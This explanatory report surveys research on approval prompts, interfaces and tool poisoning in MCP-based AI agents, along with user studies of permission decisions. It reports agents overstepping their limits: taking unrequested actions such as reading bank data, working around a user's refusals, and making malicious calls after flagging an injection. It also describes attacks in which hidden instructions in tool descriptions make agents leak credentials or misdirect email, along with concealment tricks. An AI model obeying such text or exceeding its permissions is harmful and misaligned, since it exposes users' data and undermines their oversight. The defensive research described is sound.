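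Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the projects and asked each to delete a note titled "old draft". Opencode, a coding agent, and four of the kits deleted it without an approval prompt. In another version of the test, the server rejected the deletion unless the call included a confirmation value, and the model supplied the value. Codex and another coding agent, Crush, showed the user a dialog when run interactively, and cancelling it stopped the call. A prompt would have added little here, since the user had just named the note, but software with no approval step would also let through a deletion the user never requested.

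Part of the reason for these defaults is that each developer expects another to ask. The makers of kits leave approval to the people who build applications with them. The developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS leaves its confirmation off by default on the grounds that applications ask already. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in MCP's official registry have no confirmation of their own. (They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.)

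If every application asked users to approve each tool that its provider had not labelled as safe, the share of pairings between an application and a destructive tool that lack an approval step would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. However, users would also get a prompt in 82.6% of the pairings with tools that only looked destructive, up from 32.5%.

Closed products do better, at least according to their documentation, which Yao and colleagues used to classify seven of them, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Adding these seven lowered the share of pairings without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%, almost exactly what one would expect if none of them ever ran a destructive tool without approval. That may be true, but documentation only describes what a company intends. The draft Claude created without approval shows that a product's behaviour can differ from its settings, although creating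 a draft would not count as destructive here.

A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), found that switches for turning tools on and off are more common than approval prompts. The study used a model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub, and 96.5% of the model's labels were correct in a manual check of 30 applications. Of the 1,723, 77.2% let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance, 37.2% could hold a call until the user allowed or refused it, and one in five had neither feature. With such a switch, the office assistant's user could turn email off completely, but could not allow the message to Dana while blocking one to somebody else.

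A new user may not see a program's approval step even if it has one. The two studies seem to disagree about 5ire, a desktop assistant. Majeed and colleagues describe a confirmation before each tool call that lets the user allow the tool always, never or once. Yao and colleagues found no approval step in a fresh installation. The program may have changed, or the confirmation may be off by default.

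Published reports differ on whether Cline, a coding agent, asks for approval by default. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) surveyed Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and reported that such applications ask the user to confirm each tool call by default. About a year later, Yao and colleagues found no approval step in Cline's default setup. Anyone choosing a product for its approval prompts should probably test the current version.

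### What agents' interfaces show

The four applications in *A First Look* show users nearly everything about a tool call: the tool's name, inputs and result, which the user can expand or collapse. The more detailed of two styles for listing tools also shows every tool on each connected server, with its description, inputs and a switch to turn it off. But the list doesn't show later changes to a server's tools until the application restarts its connection.

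*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of interfaces, using 22 systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each system had to be publicly available or documented in detail, interactive, able to work in several steps, and able to call tools or take other actions. The team tried the systems where possible and otherwise relied on papers and demonstrations. They grouped screenshots of each interface's parts by function and identified six design patterns.

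| Pattern | What the user gets | Effect on tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace, live or afterwards | Shows it |
| Control transfer | A way to pause the agent or take over its work | Limits it |
| Watch mode | The agent needs supervision on sensitive sites and collects less from them | Limits it |
| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask | Limits it |
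| Editable memory | A view of what the agent has stored about the user, with the power to change it | Neither, directly |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in an isolated environment | Shows where it happens; the sandbox limits it |

None of the six patterns gives users a list of the agent's tools or the tools' definitions. This suggests that designers have put more effort into showing what an agent is doing than what it could do. It doesn't prove that the 22 systems lacked such lists, because Feng and colleagues say that their patterns are not exhaustive.

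The first pattern shows users both the model's written reasoning and its tool calls. Feng and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not match the process that produced the model's action. The calls are better evidence, provided that the application's own software records them and the user isn't relying on the model's summary. A trace that lists every step may overwhelm the user, but a shorter one can leave out the step that mattered.

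Control transfer is the closest these products come to letting users perform the agent's operations themselves. ChatGPT's agent has a menu option that lets the user take over its browser. In Cocoa, a research tool for scientists, users can assign each step of the plan to the agent or to themselves with a switch beside the step. Control transfer works well when the agent uses a web page that the user can also operate.

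Feng and colleagues wanted to find features that regulators might require, and did not count how many systems follow each pattern. At least nine of the 22 systems come from academic papers. The study is therefore better evidence of what designers can build than of what an ordinary user will find.

### Asking a model to list its tools

When a product doesn't display its tools, a user can try asking the model. On April 8, Willison asked Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI, which tools it had, then asked for their exact names, inputs and descriptions. The assistant returned definitions of 16 tools (Willison, 2026, *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*).

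Some of the tools are ordinary, such as web search and image generation. Others might surprise a user who thinks of the assistant as a chat window. One starts the process of linking a Gmail or Outlook account. Another launches a second agent to do part of the work. A third searches posts on Instagram, Threads and Facebook, and can filter them by who wrote, liked or commented on them. According to its definition, it covers only posts the user may view.

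The model wrote this list itself and could have invented a plausible tool or left one out, so Willison tested several. The code tool's definition mentioned Python 3.9, and a program he had the assistant run reported version 3.9.25. A tool that locates and counts objects in pictures returned results in the three formats listed in its definition. A Meta employee later confirmed that the tools were part of the software launched with the model.

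These checks make it very likely that the listed tools existed, but they are much weaker evidence that there were no others. Checking one account on one day also can't show what tools Meta gives to other accounts, or whether it has told the model to keep a tool secret. Willison noted that Meta had not told the assistant to hide the 16 tools he obtained, which made them much easier to get.

A correct definition may still reveal little about how a tool works. Willison thought the picture tool sounded like Segment Anything, an existing Meta system for identifying objects in images. He later heard that it was a feature of the new model itself, called with special instructions. Knowing the tools also did not let him see each call in full. When he asked the assistant to analyse a picture with Python, it returned charts but did not show him the code.

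Such a list also goes out of date quickly. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* that by August Meta had released a newer version of the model and a separate coding agent. Companies could spare users the work of finding the current definitions by publishing them on a page that ordinary software generates.

### Traces, logs and stop buttons

The AI Agent Index gives the best overview of what companies disclose. For the latest edition, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents. They sent their entries to the companies for correction but received substantive comments on only four agents.

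| What the public information showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| A watch mode for critical actions | 5 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice on reaching a usage limit | 12 |

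These figures are based on documentation, and a product may have an undocumented stop button. The reported totals also don't show how many developers let users see every tool or its definition. The closest item in the Index covers the tools an agent can use to change things, and the findings describe these by product type. For example, browser agents click and type, while many business agents update customer records.

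"Usage monitoring" in the Index means statistics about activity, so the last row of the table does not show that the other 18 agents keep audit logs. For Claude Code, the Index lists only the user's ability to see how much of the model's context is in use, which would not reveal who authorised an email.

Majeed and colleagues report a much higher figure for logging, 90.8% of the applications they studied, but this logging also falls short of an audit log. They counted any application that by default records at least part of its interactions with MCP servers, even if only a connection or an error. NextChat, one of their examples, logs that it is executing a request and then runs the tool without asking for permission. Such a record may help a programmer fix a fault, but it may omit the result or who authorized the agent to act, and the user may never see it.

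Stopping an agent also works differently across products. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in ordinary chat finish a set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Staufer and colleagues found that Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, two agents that operate web browsers, gave users no easy way to steer a task once it had begun. Some business platforms only let a company stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company might then hesitate to stop one misbehaving assistant if that would also halt its customer support.

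The person affected by a business agent may not be the one who controls it. In HubSpot's Breeze, whoever sets up an agent decides whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues identified six business platforms whose agents can respond to events, such as a new email, without human involvement. If the office assistant worked this way, a calendar change could trigger it, and it might write to Dana before its user knew it had started.

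## Experiments on tool descriptions that mislead the model

The model acts on a tool's full definition, so seeing only the tool's name is not enough. Whoever writes the definition can give the agent instructions that its user has never read. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models follow such instructions and have proposed several ways to prevent it.

### How a description can mislead an agent

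*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company connected the coding application Cursor to a server with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description also instructed the model to read private files containing login credentials and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and the model did so. Cursor asked for approval first, but its dialog showed only a short summary. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, so a user would have thought they were approving a simple addition.

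In a second experiment, the agent also had a trusted server with an email tool. The description of the addition tool now contained a false rule about sending email, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The attack doesn't require the agent to call the poisoned tool. If the office assistant's user added a weather server, its tool description could cause the assistant to send the message meant for Dana to the attacker, and the user would see an ordinary call to the email tool with the wrong address. Refusing every call to the weather tool would not help, because the description affects the model as soon as the server is connected.

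A server can also present a harmless definition when the user approves it and replace it later. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

Some misleading descriptions contain no hidden instructions. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two real servers that look up programming documentation. One server's description praises its results and urges the model to use it for any coding task, and the model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other server. Ye and colleagues count this as poisoning too, although it is close to ordinary advertising.

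### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, ran the first large test. They added their own poisoned tools to 45 working MCP servers, which had 353 genuine tools in total. Language models drafted the poisoned definitions from examples, and the team then checked by hand that a genuine tool on the same server could carry out each malicious action. They report 1,348 cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

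Each case paired a poisoned tool definition with a harmless request, such as creating a file. Wang and colleagues gave the model the request and the definitions of all the tools, then recorded which tools it chose and what inputs it wrote. An attack succeeded only if the model chose a genuine tool to carry out the malicious instruction. It failed if the model ignored the instruction, refused, or called the poisoned tool itself. Calls to the poisoned tool made up 18.9% of the failures. They counted as failures because they are less stealthy, though the researchers considered them risky too. Invalid outputs were excluded from the calculation. The scores are based on the calls that the models wrote, so they do not show that any data would have left the computer.

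Across 20 agent setups, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an input in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks disguised as a useful tool succeeded 36.7% of the time, and those disguised as a background check 26.7%. Users who watch their agent's calls could miss the most successful kind of attack, because the expected tool name still appears on the screen.

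The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases, and the attacks succeeded against it 34.3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught models to recognise harmful content, but these attacks made them use a trusted tool in a normal way for an unauthorised purpose.

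More capable models were often more exposed. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, because the team could switch its reasoning mode on and off.

| Qwen3 model, by number of parameters | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Wang and colleagues explain this by saying the attacks exploit a model's ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, but the scoring may account for part of the effect. For an attack to count as a success, the model had to pick up a rule from one definition, apply it while using another tool, and write a valid call. A weak model may fail at this for the same reason it fails at ordinary multi-step tasks. The effect of size is also much less regular than the effect of reasoning, since the 14-billion-parameter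 model did best in both columns.

The wording of the attacks mattered a great deal. When the team took malicious instructions from the tool results in an older test and put them into tool definitions, the success rate fell to 0.1% or less. A rate from MCPTox therefore measures one model against one collection of texts. Those models are now old, and their scores are of little use for judging the agents people use today.

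### Tests on models from 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a larger test in July 2026, described in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 ways of running an agent: 11 kits for building agents and OpenAI's plain API. The agents really ran their tools, and the researchers planted a secret in a folder and set up a server as the attacker to see what reached it.

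| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall rate was 22.9%. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, about 3% of those with a valid result. That figure probably understates the danger, because in another 1,067 runs the model addressed the attacker through a tool that the researchers had built to record calls without sending anything.

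Refusal has changed the most since MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs and cited the poisoned description as its reason. Claude Sonnet 5 complied with the attack only ten times, but in four of those cases it made the malicious call after identifying the text as a prompt injection. A user who read only the warning might have thought the model had not made the call.

Results for the newer models do not support a general rule that capable models are more exposed. The newest Claude model resisted best among the Claude models, while Mistral's newer large model did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is the effort each company puts into training its models to resist. But the attacks came from published techniques, so some models' training may have included similar ones, and a new attack might do better.

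Attack success rates from one test carry over poorly to another. The attacks in MCPTox succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 70.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, but the two teams used different attacks and ran the model in different ways. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not check how well each model did its ordinary tasks without poisoning, so a model could have scored low because it was bad at using tools. This seems unlikely for the recent Claude models, which gave their reasons for refusing, but it could partly explain DeepSeek-R1's low score. The provider's content filter stopped some of Fable 5's runs before the model replied, and the researchers excluded these as errors. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise Fable 5's rate to 13.5%.

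The kits provided almost no protection. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The rate for Pydantic AI was lower, at 16.6%, mainly because it rejects two tools with the same name, which some of the attacks relied on. The rate for AG2 was 4.6% because it rarely completed the kind of outgoing calls the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found that none of the kits checks descriptions for instructions or detects changes to a definition.

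They reported these problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the kits, holds that the library should pass definitions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the kit Haystack, expect users to connect only to servers they trust. Yao and colleagues found that each developer likewise expected another to ask users for approval.

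### What the approval screen leaves out

Finished applications have screens and settings that a kit lacks, so they might protect users better. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four kinds of poisoned tool on seven applications in November 2025. The application or its model stopped the attack in 16 of the 28 combinations and partly stopped it in seven. The attack fully succeeded in the other five, four of which involved Cursor.

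Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their evidence is rather weak. Most of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor chose among several models by default, so its poor results may not be due to the application. Much of the protection they observed also came from the model refusing. In the test where a tool tried to make the agent run a downloaded program, Cursor and Cline ran it when the user explicitly told them to, so the attack was not really hidden. The July 2026 results are better evidence about where resistance comes from, because every kit was tested with the same models.

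Five of the seven applications in the study accepted tool definitions without any check, and the other two checked them only in part. Cline and the command-line version of Claude displayed descriptions on a settings page during setup, but users saw much less once the agent was working. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input in the approval dialog, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker could therefore hide stolen credentials in the part of an input that users would see only if they scrolled.

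*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026), a study of three MCP server implementations, found that an approval screen can omit text that the model receives, so a user who reads the whole screen may still miss some of it. MCP does not require the displayed text to match what the model receives.

### Showing and checking the full text

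The obvious remedy is to show users exactly what the model gets. Rashidi wants approval screens to reproduce the tool's definition character for character. Invariant Labs proposed that applications display descriptions in full and mark which parts the model reads. Without this, a user who approves a tool has not really agreed to its definition. But Rashidi's tests compare texts automatically, so they don't measure whether a person would notice a suspicious sentence in the middle of a long description. A user with four servers might have dozens of definitions to read, and most would be dull and harmless.

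Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that flags tool descriptions containing suspicious wording, encoded text or unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only advised the model to use a neighbouring tool, as a helpful description should. The scanner missed all attacks that arrived through a tool's results because it checked only descriptions.

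### Writing descriptions from the code

Ye and colleagues avoid the provider's description entirely. Their system, TRUSTDESC, writes a new one from the tool's code in three stages:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually reach and discards the rest, so that a feature the tool never uses does not end up in the description.
2. It removes the programmer's comments, shortens long names and filters out promotional words, because an attacker could hide misleading text there too. A language model then writes a description from what remains.
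3. It turns the claims in that description into small tasks, has an agent try them with the tool, and deletes any claim that proves false.

The third stage matters because models misread code. In one case the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula, but running the tool showed that it rejects such formulas.

The team tested TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. Half the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have favoured them slightly, but the agent also completed nearly all the tasks it had completed with the originals. With the cheapest commercial model, each description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to produce. Users would therefore lose little by replacing the provider's descriptions and might benefit, since 19 of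 the 52 originals were minimal and another seven did not explain the tool's inputs.

The direct evidence on security is thinner. Ye and colleagues collected seven published examples of poisoned tools and found none of the harmful or biased wording in the new descriptions. They read the descriptions but did not rerun the attacks. They also had a model act as an attacker, renaming parts of a tool's code to make the tool sound better. Over 15 rounds, the attacker did not improve, and agents chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time (50% would mean no preference). Less encouragingly, when they paired each tool with a copy that lacked its security checks, agents still chose the unsafe copy 41.6% of the time.

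TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it can't be used on tools that run on somebody else's computers. The office assistant's calendar and customer database would probably both fall into this group. TRUSTDESC also assumes that the code is not malicious. Protecting against a tool that steals data while doing its advertised job would require a different defence.

In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested a warning label on a tool whose description sounded harmless but whose code stole data. The label told the model to inspect the code before calling the tool, and not to call it if the code was unavailable. With the label, the share of runs in which the model at least partly went along with the attack fell from 90.6% to 9.4%. Han then planted a false memory that the user had approved the tool before, and the share rose to 61.7% despite the label. Adding a note that such memories were unverified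 lowered it to 4.4%. The model was evidently weighing one piece of text against another, which is a poor way to determine whether a user has given permission. Applications would do better to keep approvals in ordinary software, where nothing the model reads can alter them.

### Signatures and fresh approval

A signature lets an application check who wrote a tool definition and whether anyone has altered it since. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that each provider sign its definitions with a private cryptographic key, include a version number and list the permissions the tool needs. The application would verify the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and could hide or block anything unsigned. An attacker could then no longer copy the name and description of a well-known company's tool and pass the copy off as the original.

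ETDI also deals with definitions that change after approval. The application stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text the user approved. If a provider later sends a different definition, its fingerprint won't match and the application asks for approval again, even if the provider has kept the old version number. Rashidi found that MCP itself never forced a new approval. An MCP server can announce that its list of tools has changed, but the announcement only prompts the application to fetch the new list.

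This seems the easiest of the remedies to adopt, since comparing two fingerprints takes almost no time and needs no model. But honest providers also correct spelling mistakes and add features, and a user who has to approve every revision may stop reading them. An application could reduce the reading by showing only the sentences that changed. Bhatt and colleagues offer a design with sample code, and Shaikh and Montaruli leave the testing of change detection to future work, so it is still unknown how often it would interrupt people.

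A provider can change the code behind a tool without changing the tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information. They suggest including a fingerprint of the provider's formal interface in the signed definition, so that a change to the interface would trigger a new approval. But a provider could add the search without changing the interface, and the user would not be notified.

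A signature also does not show that its owner is honest. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that did its job properly while leaking confidential data. It leaked data in every trial, even with a recent runtime defence from Meta in place. Signatures and fresh approval protect users against impostors and silent edits, but to guard against a dishonest provider, a company has to limit what the tool and the agent can reach.

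### How common poisoned tools are

All the success rates above are for agents that already have a poisoned tool. The risk to users also depends on how many people connect to such a server and what their agents can reach, so a 50% success rate does not mean that half of users are at risk. The experiments cannot measure these factors because the researchers supplied the poisoned tools.

Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and associated 5.5% of them with tool poisoning. That figure gives a server nobody installs the same weight as a popular one. It also leaves out closed servers, and a suspicious pattern in a server's code or text need not mean that anyone intended an attack. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) mentions community reports of poisoned descriptions in two public registries, Smithery and Glama. Poisoned tools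 have therefore apparently appeared outside laboratories, but such reports do not show how common they are.

To estimate how often ordinary users encounter poisoned tool descriptions, researchers would need to know which servers people connect to, what each tool definition contained when the agent read it, and what the agent did next. Application makers are best placed to collect this data, but a log of only the names of the tools an agent called would not include a poisoned description that the agent read for a tool it never called.

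## Studies of how people decide on an agent's tool access

People who can see and refuse an agent's tool calls often approve calls they never asked for. In experiments where researchers planted improper calls, participants refused between 14% and 76% of them, depending on what the screen showed and whether checking was their main job. In an August 2026 experiment, allowing people to write standing rules led them to let more unrequested actions through, though such rules should leave them fewer decisions to make.

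### Standing rules compared with approving each action

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for every participant. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget, went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. The simulated assistant attempted these on its own initiative, without prompting from an attacker.

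One group allowed or refused each action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set standing rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), choosing whether the assistant should do each automatically, ask first, or never do it. Five actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

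| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants each saw about seven fewer prompts with standing rules than when approving each action. The rules did not reliably save time, because setting them took time too. The time saved would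 presumably grow with longer use, since people would set the rules only once.

Participants who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, but each still allowed almost three unrequested actions.

### Why the rules blocked so little

A standing rule settles a decision in advance only if it is set to "allow" or "never". The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

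The group faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Avoiding a firm rule about spending is understandable, since "never" would have stopped the airport ride. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing useful, because every action in the simulation was overreach. Yet 23 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They did not know what the assistant would try to do, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

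The rules helped so little because "ask" was popular, but that doesn't explain why the rules group did worse than people who got a prompt for everything. The rules group also approved each kind of overreach more often.

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
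| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the gap may arise because people who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. This can't explain the whole gap, because the 133 approvals are 54% of all 245 cases. Even if the group had refused every action that a rule settled, it would have approved more than the first group's 40%. Yan's data don't show the cause, but people who have written rules may assume that anything that still reaches them has already passed a check. Fatigue seems unlikely, since this group saw far fewer prompts than the group that approved the least overreach.

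Some participants also approved kinds of actions they had earlier rejected. Before the simulation, Yan had asked everyone how the assistant should handle examples of each kind of action. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that they had said the assistant should never attempt. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, because $12 of travel insurance can look more sensible than an unspecified purchase. Still, what people say about permissions in general does not reliably predict what they will approve.

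Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that tests its permission system by asking users whether they feel in control could therefore miss a large difference in what the agent is allowed to do.

The experiment has important limits. It simulated one day, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk. The three designs differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and how much a model decided for them, so the results do not isolate the effect of having people write their own rules. Some people in the rules group also joined later and were not randomly assigned. When Yan excluded them, only 16 people remained in that group, and it trailed the group that approved each action by a slightly larger margin, 25.0 points.

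Yan, not the participants, decided what counted as overreach. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many people would probably welcome it from a human assistant, so approving overreach is not always a mistake. Without that call, the approval rates would be 32%, 40% and 61%, and the ranking of the three designs would stay the same.

Yan suggests that narrower rules might work better. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the assistant could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. The experiment tested only the four broad categories, so people might make firmer decisions if they could make more precise ones.

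### Matching a rule to the right tools

A rule against deleting things works only if the software can identify which tools delete. Yan assigned each action in the experiment to a category by hand, but also built and separately tested a program that categorizes real tools. The program sits between the agent and an MCP server. It uses a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read each tool's definition and label what the tool can do, how sensitive its data are and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. The program then applies the user's rules to each call. If several rules match, it applies the strictest, and if the model's labels for a tool are uncertain, it prompts the user.

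Three people labelled 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, for comparison with the model's labels. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model matched the people's complete set of action labels for 69% of those 100 tools and the main action for 90%. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the complete set for 72.5%, compared with 43% for a simple search for words such as "delete".

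Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should not have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The model was rarely uncertain, even when it was wrong. When Yan ran it ten times on ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels between runs.

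A wrong label can disable a user's rule without the user noticing. The program labels tools rather than individual calls, so it would treat the office assistant's email to Dana the same way whether or not the email mentioned the hospital. It also relies on the tool definition, which an attacker may have written. Yan did not test the program against misleading definitions and does not consider it reliable enough as a security boundary on its own.

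### Sharing data that a task does not need

To refuse a call, a person needs some idea of what the task requires. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could agree or refuse, either once or permanently. In five questions, the assistant asked for some data that the task did not need.

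The study opened with questions about privacy, which tend to make participants more cautious, and each permission question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much. Participants still chose "always share" for about 34% of the data and "never share" for 11%. For the rest, they decided for that occasion only, much as Yan's participants preferred "ask". They were most willing to grant permanent access for entertainment (56%) and least willing for finance (22%).

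Unnecessary requests made people more cautious. The share of participants who granted permanent access at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, and the share who refused permanently at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. The drop in grants may partly reflect fewer chances to grant access, since only a quarter of the questions contained unnecessary data. The rise in refusals is more convincing because it occurred even though participants also had fewer chances to refuse.

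Participants sometimes shared data even when they recognised that a task did not need it. Wu and colleagues also asked them which data each task required. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it was not. Only 3% of participants never shared more than a task required.

People also withheld data that a task required, and did so 46% of the time for Social Security numbers. Wu and colleagues point out that this may be deliberate, because a person can reasonably prefer to give up a service rather than share the data. Sharing data that brings no benefit is harder to defend as a reasonable preference, although the data in this study were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sharing them.

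Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that could make such decisions for the user. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and some background, such as age and attitude to privacy, along with recommendations drawn from people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, while always predicting permission would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's decisions, the predictor's accuracy was 66.9%. With answers to between one and four earlier questions, it rose to 77.7%.

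The predictor wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the user would have refused. Wu and colleagues could raise its accuracy to 94.4% by using only its most confident predictions, but these covered just 26% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

These scores probably overstate how well the predictor works, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on permanent decisions. They left out the cases where people wanted to decide again next time, which were more common and are likely harder to predict. A more basic problem is that a predictor learns what people do, so if they overshare, an accurate predictor will overshare for them, and do it faster than they would.

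### What people say they do and want

Software practitioners see more permission prompts than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, which nobody checked against records of what they had approved.

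In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most reported taking more care when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%), or made an unexpected request (64%). One interviewee felt that having to approve everything defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

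About 62% of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant it administrator rights. Some of Yan's participants approved what they had earlier ruled out, so such statements, even if sincere, need to be checked against behaviour.

Refusing a request may also fail to prevent what worried the user. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Someone who stops an agent from reading a password file might be happy for it to get the password elsewhere, or might not want it to use the password at all. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change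 one project, and it also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but the interviewee didn't want.

When asked what they would like, 58% of respondents chose lasting information such as audit logs, 56% wanted finer control over permissions, and 46% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. However, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. Wanting more information is therefore weak evidence that people would read it as they work. This matters less for audit logs, which can be useful even if nobody opens them until something has gone wrong.

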